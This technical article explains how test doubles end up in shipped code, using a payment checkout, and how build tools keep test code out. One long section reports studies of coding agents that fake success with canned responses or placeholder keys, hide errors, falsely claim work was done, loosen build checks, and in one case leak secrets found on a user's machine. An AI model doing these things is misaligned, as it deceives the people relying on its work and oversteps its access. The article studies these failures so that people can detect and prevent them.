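# Keeping test doubles and fake clients out of production code

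## What test doubles are and how they reach shipped code

A test double is an object or function that stands in for a real dependency, such as a database, a mail server or a card payment processor, while tests run. It accepts the same calls as the real dependency. A test that called the real one every time would run slowly and fail whenever the network failed, and it could charge somebody's card. The name comes from the stunt double who takes the leading actor's place in a dangerous scene, a comparison Meszaros (2007) made in *Test Double Patterns*, a chapter of his handbook on test automation. Programmers often call any test double a "mock", as Hora and Robbes (2026) do in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, although "mock" is also the name of one particular kind.

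A test double causes problems when it also runs in the program that customers use. Each call to it returns a plausible answer but has no real effect. A programmer can cause this with one careless line, and so can a coding agent, which is an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a repository to complete a task. Agents sometimes write a double into the program itself when they cannot reach the real service.

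### A checkout that needs a payment service

Take an online shop, written in Python, whose checkout must charge the customer's card through an outside payment company. Four short files do the work (import lines omitted):

```python
# shop/payments/gateway.py
class PaymentGateway(Protocol):
    def charge(self, card: str, amount: int) -> bool: ...

# shop/payments/http_gateway.py
class HttpPaymentGateway(PaymentGateway):
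    def charge(self, card, amount):
        reply = requests.post(PAYMENTS_URL,
                              json={"card": card, "amount": amount})
        reply.raise_for_status()
        return reply.json()["approved"]

# shop/checkout.py
class Checkout:
    def __init__(self, gateway: PaymentGateway):
        self.gateway = gateway

    def place_order(self, order, card):
        if not self.gateway.charge(card, order.total):
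            raise PaymentDeclined(order.id)
        order.mark_paid()

# shop/main.py
checkout = Checkout(HttpPaymentGateway())
```

`PaymentGateway` is a service interface, the type through which the program calls an outside service. It specifies only that a call takes a card and an amount and returns `True` if the payment company approved the charge. `HttpPaymentGateway` is the real client. It sends the request over the network with `requests`, a Python library for web traffic, and raises an error if the company's server fails. `Checkout` accepts any `PaymentGateway`. The single line in `main.py` is the wiring, the code or configuration that determines which implementation of a service interface the running program gets. All four files are production modules, meaning that the build includes them in the shipped program. Tests are in a separate `tests` folder.

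*Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, works through almost the same case with a credit card service, and rules out using the real service in tests because of the transaction fees. It uses the term "seam" for a place where a test can swap one implementation for another. The usual way to make one is dependency injection, in which a class receives the objects it needs instead of creating them, as `Checkout` does above. Whoever calls the constructor must then supply a suitable implementation. This is a good design, but it lets `main.py` pass in a double as easily as a test can.

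### The kinds of double

Meszaros sorted doubles into five kinds, and Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, condensed the scheme into definitions of a line each. In tests of the checkout they look like this, with fixtures added because doubles so often return them:

- A *dummy* fills a parameter and does nothing else: `Checkout(gateway=None)`, in a test that never places an order.
- A *stub* returns fixed answers: `def charge(self, card, amount): return False`, to test what the checkout does after a refusal.
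- A *spy* is a stub that also records its calls: `self.calls.append((card, amount)); return True`.
- A *mock*, in the strict sense, holds expectations about its calls and fails the test if a call departs from them: `assert (card, amount) == ("card-1", 4200); return True`.
- A *fake* has a working but simplified implementation: `self.ledger.append((card, amount)); return card not in self.blocked`.
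- A *fixture* is fixed data that somebody prepared for tests: `TEST_ORDER = {"id": 17, "total": 4200}`.

The word "fixture" has more than one meaning. In Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Fixtures*, it means sample data, which by default sits in files under the test folder. In *About fixtures*, part of the documentation for the Python testing tool pytest, it means the whole prepared context of a test, including a configured database. The narrower Rails sense is the useful one here.

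Fakes can be harder to notice in production than other test doubles because they behave more like real components. On The Clean Code Blog (2014), Robert Martin described a mock as a kind of spy, a spy as a kind of stub and a stub as a kind of dummy, but put fakes outside that family because only they have business behaviour. His example is an authorizer that admits every user named Bob. Meszaros notes that a fake keeps its interactions consistent, so values from earlier calls often come back as the results of later ones. A fake payment gateway can therefore list yesterday's charges and refuse a blocked card. Fowler warns in his definition that a fake usually takes some shortcut that makes it unsuitable for production, but somebody using the shop may see no sign of that shortcut.

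### Five routes into production

An *imported double* is the plainest case. Somebody wrote a fake for the tests, and a production module imports it.

```python
# shop/main.py
from tests.fakes import FakePaymentGateway
checkout = Checkout(FakePaymentGateway())
```

This runs only if the build packages the `tests` folder with the program. If it does, the shop takes orders without charging customers.

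A *library mock* needs no fake, because a mocking library can create an object on demand that accepts any call.

```python
# shop/main.py
from unittest.mock import MagicMock
checkout = Checkout(MagicMock())
```

Python's *unittest.mock* is documented as a testing library, but it comes with every standard Python installation, so a production module can import it as easily as a test can. If a mock reaches production, the result depends on the library's defaults. When a `MagicMock` replaces the payment gateway, `charge` returns another `MagicMock`, which is true by default, according to the copy of the library's documentation in the repository of the build tool Bazel. The line `if not self.gateway.charge(...)` therefore never leads to `PaymentDeclined`, and every order is treated as paid. In Mockito, a mocking library for Java, a mocked method that returns a boolean returns `false` by default.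 A Java shop with the same mistake would refuse every card, and the first customers would complain. The Python failure is worse because the payments appear to succeed.

A *hand-written double* is a new class in a production module that implements the service interface in memory.

```python
# shop/payments/simple_gateway.py
class SimplePaymentGateway(PaymentGateway):
    def __init__(self):
        self.charges = []

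    def charge(self, card, amount):
        self.charges.append((card, amount))
        return True

# shop/main.py
checkout = Checkout(SimplePaymentGateway())
```

A hand-written test double needs neither a test folder nor a mocking library. Hora and Robbes found such doubles in the test code of large projects, with names that identify them as doubles, such as `RemoteServiceStub` and `MockLabelService` in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Python doesn't require such names. A double called `SimplePaymentGateway` looks like a modest first version of the real client, and its author may have intended it as one.

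With a *canned response*, even the new class disappears. The class that bears the real client's name returns fixed success data.

```python
# shop/payments/http_gateway.py
class HttpPaymentGateway(PaymentGateway):
    def charge(self, card, amount):
        return True  # TODO: call the payment API
```

The method body is the same as that of the "trivial test double" that Trenk and Bly give as a harmless example; only the class name and the folder have changed. Writing such code as a temporary step is also an accepted practice. Meszaros describes a Temporary Test Stub, an empty shell of a real class with hard-coded return statements, which the programmer replaces once the real component exists. Fowler describes the same habit in test-driven development, where the programmer hard-codes the response that the test needs, gets the test to pass, and then writes proper code. The harm comes when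 the programmer stops before writing the real code, which is easy to do because the test already passes.

The canned response has a subtler form in which the network call is present and correct, and the fixed answer sits in the error handler:

```python
    def charge(self, card, amount):
        try:
            reply = requests.post(PAYMENTS_URL,
                                  json={"card": card, "amount": amount})
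            reply.raise_for_status()
            return reply.json()["approved"]
        except requests.RequestException:
            return True
```

This client normally charges cards, but during an outage at the payment company it approves every payment. Because the handler swallows the error, no exception reaches the logs and no alarm goes off. Its author may have wanted to keep the shop open through a brief failure. That is a legitimate aim if the code also saves the unpaid order and retries the charge later, but this code does neither.

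The last case is the *configured double*, a fake that the team deliberately keeps among the production modules so that developers can run the shop on a laptop without an account at the payment company. A setting determines whether the shop uses the fake or the real client.

```python
# shop/main.py
if os.environ.get("PAYMENT_GATEWAY") == "http":
    checkout = Checkout(HttpPaymentGateway())
else:
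    checkout = Checkout(FakePaymentGateway())  # from shop.payments.fake
```

Every line of this code is deliberate, and the fault is in the server's configuration. If the `PAYMENT_GATEWAY` variable is missing or misspelled, the `else` branch lets customers take goods without paying. If the shop runs on several servers and only one lacks the variable, some customers pay and others do not, which is harder to diagnose than a total failure. The practice is old. Meszaros mentions procedural programs that switch to a stub when a "Debugging" flag is set, and files the technique under "Test Logic in Production".

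All five routes lead to the same damage, unless the double refuses every charge. `place_order` marks the order as paid, the warehouse ships it, and the shop never receives the money. Someone finds out, perhaps weeks later, when the shop's accounts don't match the payment company's. By then, a fake that kept its ledger in memory will have lost it in a restart, so the record of who should have paid may also be gone.

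### Why the tests pass

A typical test of the checkout builds its own `Checkout`:

```python
# tests/test_checkout.py
def test_order_becomes_paid():
    order = Order(id=17, total=4200)
    Checkout(FakePaymentGateway()).place_order(order, "card-1")
    assert order.paid
```

This test never executes `main.py`, so its result would be the same whether the wiring contained the real client, an imported fake or a `MagicMock`. The test does establish that the checkout behaves correctly if the gateway behaves like the fake. Hora and Robbes note that, in general, a test with mocks guarantees success only if the mocks match the real implementations.

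Tests of the gateway itself do little better. A test that `SimplePaymentGateway` returns `True` and records the charge passes, because the class does exactly that. A test that `HttpPaymentGateway` approves a valid card also passes, because the method approves everything. A test that simulates a network failure and expects an exception could expose the error handler, but whoever wrote the handler to return `True` probably wrote the test to expect `True` as well.

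Meszaros points out that a test with a double exercises the program in a different configuration from the one in production, so he wants at least one test that runs without the double. Trenk and Bly likewise want larger tests with the real implementation to supplement the small ones. This is sound advice, but a larger test detects a leftover double only if it checks something the double cannot produce, such as an entry in the payment company's own test account, or a refusal for a card that the company is known to reject. Suppose the test starts the shop through `main.py`, places an order and checks that `order.paid` is true. With a hand-written double in the wiring, it still passes, because the double supplies the expected answer. Even a test with the right check can miss a double chosen by configuration, if the test environment sets `PAYMENT_GATEWAY` properly and the production server does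 not.

### What the dependency graph shows

If tests cannot be relied on to find these doubles, the structure of the code may give them away. The dependency graph of a program is the network of which file, class or package uses which other. Each file is a point, and each import or use is an arrow. In the correct shop, arrows run from `main` to `checkout` and `http_gateway`, from both of those to `gateway`, and from `http_gateway` out to the `requests` library. A tool can compute the graph from the source code without running the program, which makes it cheap to check on every change. The five routes alter it as follows:

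| Route | Arrow that should not be there | Arrow that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Imported double | `main` → `tests.fakes` | `main` → `http_gateway` |
| Library mock | `main` → `unittest.mock` | `main` → `http_gateway` |
| Hand-written double | none that looks wrong | `main` → `http_gateway`; nothing leads from `simple_gateway` to `requests` |
| Canned response, always | none | `http_gateway` → `requests` |
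| Canned response, in the error handler | none | none |
| Configured double | none | none |

Imported doubles and library mocks are the easiest to detect, because production modules have no reason to use `tests` or `unittest.mock`. Anyone can write that rule in advance without knowing what the application does.

The hand-written double adds an arrow from `main` to `simple_gateway` and another from `simple_gateway` to the interface. A real client for a second payment company would add the same two. The double differs because it is presented as a client for an outside service but uses nothing that could reach one, and the always-canned client has the same gap. A check can detect this gap only if somebody has first written down what a client must use. Even then, the check is unreliable here, because a leftover `import requests` at the top of the file restores the missing arrow while the method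 still returns `True`.

The error handler doesn't change the graph, because the real network call is still in the code and the fault is in what one branch returns. The graph of the configured double is also the same in a correct deployment and a broken one. It contains arrows to both gateways, as the team intended. A variable on the server determines which gateway is used, so the same build can charge cards on one machine and not on another.

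## Why coding agents write mocks into production modules

A human programmer usually leaves a test double in production code through oversight or haste. A coding agent can do so because it often has to connect a program to a service it cannot reach.

### From a failed call to a canned answer

Suppose the shop has the `PaymentGateway` interface and the checkout but no real client yet, and the shop's owner asks a coding agent to connect the checkout to the payment company. The agent reads the existing files, writes a first version of `HttpPaymentGateway`, and runs it, but the call to the payment company fails.

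Coding agents commonly write mocks because they lack network access or credentials for the real service. They often run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses they can use, and the sandbox may block all network traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, the safety document for one of the company's coding models, lists sandboxing and configurable network access as safeguards. Credentials may be missing because the owner has withheld them. A payment company, for example, gives each shop a secret key, and a careful owner keeps that key where automated programs can't read it.

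`requests` raises a `ConnectionError` if there is no network. If the key is missing or invented, the company's server typically returns HTTP 401 ("unauthorized"), which `raise_for_status` also turns into an exception. The handler shown earlier, `except requests.RequestException: return True`, catches both.

The agent could still write a real client without a key, using the payment company's documentation. It could test the checkout with a double in the `tests` folder and tell the owner that the client has never run against the real service. It could also stop and ask for a key. But if it keeps editing until the program runs without errors, the shortest edit is a `return True`, either as the whole method or in the error handler. The shop then starts, an order goes through and the tests pass, so the agent sees the same output as it would after a finished integration.

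### The journal app with a placeholder key

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, saw this sequence while building more than 15 applications with the coding agents and app-building tools Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The researchers worked by "vibe coding", prompting an agent repeatedly without reading the code it writes. They logged every failure up to November 2025, several hundred in all, and sorted them into nine patterns.

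In one pattern, which involves connections to outside services, agents sometimes made up an API key or environment variable instead of asking for the real one. For example, a journal app has a "Generate AI Summary" button that is supposed to produce a short title for the day's entry. The agent built the feature around a placeholder key, so the call fails and the app shows a fixed sentence that begins "Today was a good day". A user who had a good day might not notice that the summary wasn't generated from their entry.

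The error handler returns this canned response when the credential is missing. If the payment client had the same design and the shop went live with the placeholder key still in its settings, every charge would fail but the handler would report it as approved.

A second example, from a journal app, is less dangerous. When the summary feature fails, the code catches the error and writes it to the browser's developer console, while the screen stays at "Generating…". The user can at least see that something is stuck, but not why. The researchers attribute both examples to the agents' habit of prioritizing code that runs over code that is correct, and of suppressing errors instead of reporting them.

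The researchers reported which tools showed which pattern but gave no counts, so an owner cannot use the results to estimate how often to expect a canned answer. They also chose the applications and wrote the prompts themselves, and the models are about a year old. Still, they used leading tools in the ordinary way and did not try to trick the agents.

### Reports from users

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers a larger set of cases. It draws on 16,586 GitHub issues, the public reports users file about a tool's faults, from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues looked like safety failures, meaning unintended harm during normal use, such as deleted files or false reports of success. Human annotators confirmed 547 of the 789 issues selected this way. The paper sorts these incidents into 33 risk types, and an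 incident can have more than one.

Four of the types are close to the problem of this section:

| Risk type | What the agent does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | claims an action or an investigation with no evidence of having carried it out | 86 |
| Fabrication | forges evidence of success, such as terminal logs or data fields | 53 |
| False Assurance | presents a flawed or unverified solution with great confidence | 50 |
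| Evasive Repair | hides an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause | 13 |

The first three types add up to 189 and concern what the agent tells the user. Evasive Repair concerns the code and is the type most similar to the canned response. In the researchers' example, an agent got rid of a type error by commenting out the validation logic and leaving TODO notes. None of the four definitions mentions a test double, and Al Hasan and Biswas don't report how many agents replaced a real service with one.

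The researchers probably put some such cases under other labels. In one issue title, a user complains that the model "replaced working data injection with placeholders", which sounds much like a double in a production module. The researchers use this issue as their example of Fabrication, because the agent then invented a Git history that blamed the crash on somebody else. Their example of Destructive Operations is an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines of replacements that did not work. The figure of 13 is therefore a poor estimate of how many of the 547 users found fake code in place of real code.

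Missing credentials can also lead an agent to use real secrets instead of writing a mock. One user asked for help with an endpoint that returned an authorization error. The agent searched the user's machine, found secrets in a file named `.env.server` and put them into a network command, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. A double in a test would have done far less harm, and Al Hasan and Biswas remark that the agent could have asked for a test token or mocked the authentication safely.

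These are counts of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. According to the paper, they therefore can't be used to estimate how often a given kind of task fails, and issue trackers favour failures that are severe and easy to see. A mock payment gateway that approves every charge is hard to notice, so issue trackers are likely to under-report it.

### Mocks in agents' tests

The largest count of agents' mocks comes from Hora and Robbes, who examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. They identified 48,563 of these as agents' work from the author and co-author lines. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Part of the gap could come from the kind of project that uses agents, but it narrows only to 36% against 28% in repositories with higher agent activity.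 Agents mostly used mocks, while other authors also used many fakes and spies.

The researchers looked only at files whose names or folders mark them as tests, and they recognised a double by words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" in its identifiers. They would miss a `SimplePaymentGateway` in `shop/payments` because of its folder, and they would miss it even in `tests` because of its name. Mocks in test files are also where they belong. The 36% shows that agents readily use doubles when they write tests, but it doesn't measure how often they put doubles in production modules.

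### Experiments with impossible tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment close to a direct test of what coding agents do when a service is unavailable. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as missing network access, missing hardware, or more work than they could finish. It then measured how often a model's response was deceptive, meaning that it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The older model, o3, was deceptive in 47% of cases and the newer gpt-5-thinking in 17%. The newer model was deceptive less often on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

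OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks like these and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. The drop shows that such training works on similar tasks, but the drop may be smaller on tasks that look less like the training.

The measure also covers only whether the agent's message is honest, not whether the code contains a test double. An agent that writes `SimplePaymentGateway` into the shop and says so in its closing message counts as honest, but the double still ships if the owner skims the message. If an agent writes a correct client but falsely claims to have tested it live, it counts as deceptive even though its code may work. To measure mock substitution, an experimenter would have to withhold the payment service and then inspect both the code and the message. None of the studies in this section reports results for both.

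Deception rates also depend heavily on the definition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran its own impossible coding task in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. It first reported covert actions in 57% of cases, but the rate fell to 2.1% after it adopted a stricter definition of deception. OpenAI's 47% and 17% are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how often agents mislead their users.

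Both of those models are from 2025 and have had several successors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception checks on prompts that represent ordinary user traffic, mainly to catch a newer model behaving worse than its predecessor. The checks are sensible for that purpose, but they do not isolate cases in which a service is missing.

### Refused calls and partial data

A better-controlled experiment shows which kinds of failure lead agents to invent things. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 multi-step tasks that involved real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. In 2,100 runs, they made one tool call go wrong in one of nine ways. A grader compared each final answer with the known correct one and marked it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or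 an honest failure. Every task had another route to the right answer, and valid workarounds counted as correct.

Overall, 45.6% of the runs ended correctly, 17.3% in fabrication and 37.1% in honest failure. The rates differed a good deal by fault:

| What went wrong | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| File permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
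| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Authorization missing | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

In one run, a truncated read returned half of the rows in a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as total revenue. The correct figure was 48,750 dollars. To check that the content of the reply caused such errors, the researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure fixed and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated data in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and in 16.0% of runs with a plain refusal. They almost always accepted damaged or partial data at the first attempt, and in 91% of those runs they repeated the call at most once.

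Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but the difference they report is small. The fault explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%. Fabrication rates also varied widely between models, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

These agents answered questions rather than building software, so the percentages do not transfer to the shop, but the contrast between refusals and partial data probably does. A `ConnectionError` is hard to mistake for an approved payment, so an agent in a sealed sandbox most likely has clear evidence that its call failed. If it then writes `return True`, it is hiding a failure that is plain in its own output. A service that partly works may be the greater risk. For example, if the payment company's test server approves every card and omits fields that a real reply would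 contain, an agent could build the client around those replies and never see an error.

A coding agent can also admit in its message that it failed, yet leave the code that invents an approval in the file, where it runs for every customer. The question tasks did not allow this, because an agent that has to report a total must either state a number or admit that it has none.

### Why training may favour the fallback

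In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes the same habit from daily use of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He had asked Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic, a job for the Louvain clustering algorithm. Agents given such a task, he writes, usually add a simpler fallback in case the algorithm fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. In his experience, they constantly write code that calls an AI model but falls back to a hard-coded reply, or code that collects data from an API but silently fills the gaps with placeholders. He gives no counts, but the Columbia group recorded the same patterns.

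Goedecke's best guess at the cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward when its output passes some check, though he has no inside knowledge of the training. If the check tests whether the code runs, a path that always returns something will raise the score. OpenAI gives this guess some support, writing that models may learn to cheat or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. The improvement after OpenAI began to reward honest admissions also fits this explanation, although the two models it compared differed in other ways.

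The selection of training examples could have a similar effect. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a study of how to set the permissions of an agent's helpers, describes a run in which an agent had to schedule social media posts through a service called Buffer. Buffer returned a 401 error, and the agent reported that the run was blocked, leaving the lists of profiles and posts empty. A judge rejected the report because it was effectively empty. That was reasonable, since no campaign had taken place. But the study kept only runs that passed, so its collection excluded this honest record of a refused call. Although this is a single case, a model that learned only from such collections would see few examples of an agent reporting that it was blocked.

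### When a fallback is what the user wants

Goedecke thinks silent fallbacks do the most damage in prototypes, where the programmer tries out an idea without reading the code and cannot tell whether the idea or the fallback produced the result. He finds them merely annoying in changes to an existing product, because the programmer can remove them before submitting the change. But to do that, the programmer has to read every line and recognise the fallback. The people the Columbia group had in mind do not read the code at all, and even a reviewer who does may mistake a tidy `except` block in a payment client for good practice.

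Using a fallback is often good practice. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a program keeps its main function going after a part of it fails. If a shop's recommendation service is down, the product page can show last month's bestsellers instead, and most owners would want that. If an agent let the exception through, the failure of a minor feature would take down the whole page. A ban on all fallbacks would therefore make some programs worse. Kaynar and colleagues took a similar view in their grading and did not count it as wrong when an agent got the right answer from another source.

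The useful question is whether the substitute result is true. A list of bestsellers is what it appears to be, provided the page does not call it a personal recommendation. An approval that the payment client makes up during an outage is false. The shop can stay open without the false answer if the checkout has a third outcome:

```python
# shop/checkout.py
    def place_order(self, order, card):
        try:
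            approved = self.gateway.charge(card, order.total)
        except GatewayUnavailable:
            order.mark_awaiting_payment()
            return
        if not approved:
            raise PaymentDeclined(order.id)
        order.mark_paid()
```

Here the real client raises `GatewayUnavailable` when it cannot reach the payment company, and the warehouse holds the goods until a later charge succeeds. But if the connection broke after the request arrived, the company may already have charged the card, so the shop has to check before it tries again.

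A fallback can return a real result and still leave the user unsure which code ran. Goedecke had asked for a test of the Louvain method on his wiki, so he needed to know whether that method or the alphabetical fallback had grouped the pages. If the fallback had recorded its use in a log or on the screen, he would have known.

The owner's request seldom specifies what should happen during an outage. "Connect the checkout to the payment company" leaves open whether the shop should close, hold the orders, or ship small ones on trust and collect payment later. Any of these can be reasonable, depending on how much money the owner is willing to risk, which an agent can find out by asking.

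## Keeping test code out of the build

The oldest protection against leftover test doubles is to build the program without its test code. A compiler or interpreter looks for imported code in a fixed list of places, which Java programmers call the classpath. If the production build's list omits the test folder and the mocking libraries, a production module that imports from either will fail to compile or will stop with an error when it starts, even if no reviewer noticed the double.

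Some build tools raise this error earlier than others. The timing matters for a coding agent because it can react only to errors that occur in its own sandbox.

### Errors at compile time

Suppose the shop were written in Java and built with Maven, a widely used build tool. Maven keeps production code in `src/main/java` and tests in `src/test/java`, and compiles the production code first. The build file, `pom.xml`, gives each library a scope:

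```xml
<dependency>
  <groupId>org.mockito</groupId>
  <artifactId>mockito-core</artifactId>
  <version>5.14.2</version>
  <scope>test</scope>
</dependency>
```

Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism* defines six scopes, including `test`, which makes a library available only while Maven compiles and runs the tests. If Mockito has `test` scope and `Main.java` creates its gateway with `Mockito.mock(PaymentGateway.class)`, compilation fails with `package org.mockito does not exist`. Test dependencies also don't carry over from one project to another, so if the shop uses a currency library that needs Mockito only for its own tests, Maven doesn't add Mockito to the shop.

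Gradle, the other common Java build tool, groups code into source sets, each with its own list of libraries. Gradle's *Testing in Java & JVM projects* describes the `test` source set, which gets its libraries from entries such as `testImplementation`. Production code that uses one of these libraries fails with the same compiler error.

`go build` skips every file whose name ends in `_test.go`, while `go test` compiles those files together with the rest of their Go package. If `main.go` uses a `FakeGateway` defined in `fake_test.go`, the build fails with `undefined: FakeGateway`. `go build` also fails on a package that contains only test files, and one of Go's own test scripts checks for the message "no non-test Go files in".

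In Rust, the compiler includes a module marked `#[cfg(test)]` only in test builds. Libraries that only the tests need go under `[dev-dependencies]` in `Cargo.toml`. Rust's *Development dependencies* gives the example of a library that prints colourful comparisons when a test fails, with a comment that non-test code cannot use it. A production module that tries to import either a test module or a test library gets an `unresolved import` error.

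Bazel, a build tool for large repositories, attaches the restriction to the code itself. Its unit is the target, such as a library or a program, and a target can have the attribute `testonly = True`. According to Bazel's *common definitions*, only other test-only targets may then depend on it. VirtusLab's *1.2.4 testonly Attribute*, part of a Bazel tutorial, shows the error for a server that uses a test helper. With the shop's names, it would read:

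```
non-test target '//shop:server' depends on testonly target
'//shop/testing:fakes' and doesn't have testonly attribute set
```

Bazel raises this error while it analyses the dependency graph, before it compiles anything. Apache Maven's *Maven Dependencies* explains that a dependency's scope in Maven belongs to the project that uses the library, not to the library itself. Each project therefore decides whether Mockito is a test library. In Bazel, the team that owns a fake makes that decision once for every project that uses it.

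The attribute must also be set on every target that depends on a test-only target, directly or indirectly. Developers of Gerrit, a code review tool from the Android Open Source Project (2016), marked one test utility as test-only and then needed a second change because they had missed the targets that depended on it indirectly.

### Errors on the server

Python does not look up imports until the program runs. The shop's build packs the program into a wheel, the standard archive for installing Python software, and a setting in `pyproject.toml` selects the folders:

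```toml
[tool.setuptools.packages.find]
include = ["shop*"]
```

When the build excludes the `tests` folder, the line `from tests.fakes import FakePaymentGateway` in `main.py` raises `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'tests'` on the server. The shop's application then fails to start, so the owner soon learns of the error.

The same line works on a developer's laptop and in an agent's sandbox, because the whole repository is there. It also works on a server that runs a copy of the repository instead of the installed wheel. An import inside a function fails only when the function first runs, which could be days after the release. A team can make the error appear earlier by installing the wheel in an empty environment on every change and importing the program from there:

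```
python -m build --wheel
python -m venv /tmp/clean
/tmp/clean/bin/pip install dist/*.whl
cd /tmp && /tmp/clean/bin/python -c "import shop.main"
```

The `cd` is necessary because Python also searches the current folder, and in the repository it would find `tests` again.

JavaScript projects list their libraries in `package.json`, under either `dependencies` or `devDependencies`. The package manager npm installs both groups on a developer's machine, but running `npm install --omit=dev` on a server leaves out the second. If the mocking library Sinon is in that group, a module that loads it on the server fails with `Cannot find module 'sinon'`.

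Because that error comes so late, a contributor to npm's project template proposed a lint rule against importing development libraries in shipped code. In the discussion of npm's fix, a reviewer wanted the rule to name the two folders that the template publishes, `bin` and `lib`, because listing where the code is takes less effort than listing where it isn't. For the same reason, `include = ["shop*"]` is better than excluding `tests`, which would miss a `testing` folder added later.

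| Tool | What stays out of production | When the error appears | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, Gradle | test libraries and test source folders | compiling production code | `package org.mockito does not exist` |
| Go | files ending in `_test.go` | `go build` | `undefined: FakeGateway` |
| Rust | `#[cfg(test)]` code, `dev-dependencies` | `cargo build` | `unresolved import` |
| Bazel | `testonly` targets | analysis, before compiling | `depends on testonly target` |
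| Python | folders outside the wheel, development libraries | when the import runs on the server | `No module named 'tests'` |
| npm | `devDependencies` | when the module loads on the server | `Cannot find module 'sinon'` |

### Code that gets through anyway

The import check does not catch `from unittest.mock import MagicMock`, because `unittest.mock` comes with Python and is present even in the empty environment above. A separately installed library such as `responses`, which fakes replies to `requests`, would be missing there, so importing it would fail. A lint rule on imports is simpler than deleting `unittest` from the servers by hand, since other libraries may import it.

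Many JavaScript projects have a different gap because they use a bundler, a tool that follows a program's imports and copies everything it finds into a few files for delivery. The bundler runs on a build machine, where the development libraries are installed, and by default it copies an imported library whether `package.json` lists it under `dependencies` or `devDependencies`. If `checkout.js` imports Sinon, the files delivered to customers include Sinon, and no error appears because the server doesn't need to find the library separately.

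The compiled languages close both gaps, but only as long as the build file stays as it is. In the Maven example, one deleted line is enough:

```diff
   <artifactId>mockito-core</artifactId>
   <version>5.14.2</version>
-  <scope>test</scope>
```

Apache Maven gives a library `compile` scope when none is stated, which puts it on every classpath, including the shipped program's. Maven also passes compile-scoped libraries on to dependent projects, so an internal library that omits the `test` scope for Mockito can bring Mockito into projects that don't declare it. The equivalent mistake in Gradle is declaring a test library with `implementation` instead of `testImplementation`, and in Rust it is listing the library under `[dependencies]` instead of `[dev-dependencies]` in `Cargo.toml`.

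A coding agent may make this edit because the message `package org.mockito does not exist` usually means that a library is missing from the build file, and the usual fix is to add it. Bazel's error points more directly to a bad fix, since it ends by noting that the server "doesn't have testonly attribute set". An agent that sets the attribute marks the production server as test-only, and the build passes unless another production target depends on the server. In 2015, a user filed an issue with Go asking that `go build` suggest renaming the file whenever a missing definition was in a `_test.go` file. An agent that followed that suggestion would put the fake into the shipped program. The studies of agents in the previous section did not count such edits, so their frequency is unknown.

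Maven's `dependency:analyze` command warns about libraries that only test classes use but that lack `test` scope, so it doesn't detect production code that calls a test library. After the edit above, it would report Mockito only until `Main.java` called `Mockito.mock`. The warning can also be misleading. In Apache Maven's *Non-test scoped and transitive dependencies in compile scope*, a user complained about a warning for a library that the tests used directly and the production code needed indirectly. Giving that library `test` scope could have broken the program.

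As a stricter check, Maven's Enforcer plugin can fail the build if a dependency matches a banned pattern such as `org.mockito:*:*:jar:compile`, which covers Mockito at compile scope. But an agent that can edit `pom.xml` can also edit the ban. Requiring a person to approve any change to a build file is stronger, and it is practical because these files change less often than code and the suspicious edits are short.

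Bazel projects need a similar check on the `testonly` attribute, because a team can make every target in a folder test-only by default, but a single target can opt out with `testonly = False`. Aspect's *Preventing production code depending on experiments* recommends running a query on every change to find targets in the folder that aren't marked test-only, and failing the check if there are any.

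`alias()` gives an existing target a second name, but it ignores `testonly`, according to Bazel's *Explicitly mention that `alias()` ignores `testonly`*. Suppose a team has a fake login library that a few approved production programs can use, and it publishes a test-only alias to offer the library to all tests. The alias would also make the fake login available to production code, and the query would not show the problem, because the alias does have the attribute.

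### Production code missing from the tests

Rust's conditional compilation can also leave the real code out of the tests:

```rust
impl PaymentGateway for HttpPaymentGateway {
    #[cfg(not(test))]
    fn charge(&self, card: &str, amount: u64) -> bool {
        send_to_payment_company(card, amount)
    }

    #[cfg(test)]
    fn charge(&self, _card: &str, _amount: u64) -> bool {
        true
    }
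}
```

The shipped program contains only the real method, so no double reaches production. But because the tests contain only the double, they would all still pass if the real method sent the amount in euros where the payment company expects cents.

Clippy, Rust's official linter, has a rule called `cfg_not_test` that flags code excluded from test builds. The rule's source code in the Rust repository lists two reasons for it. A coverage report counts only code in the test build, so it can show 100% even if the real `charge` method has never run. The rule also discourages excessive mocking. It is off by default.

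The rule looks for the word `test` under an odd number of `not`s, so it also finds `all(unix, not(test))`. It misses the same trick when the condition has another name, such as `#[cfg(not(feature = "fake-payments"))]`. That version is more dangerous, because a wrong build setting would ship the canned method. The rule also does not flag `SimplePaymentGateway`, which is in both builds. It therefore checks that the tests compile the code that ships, but not whether that code is a real implementation.

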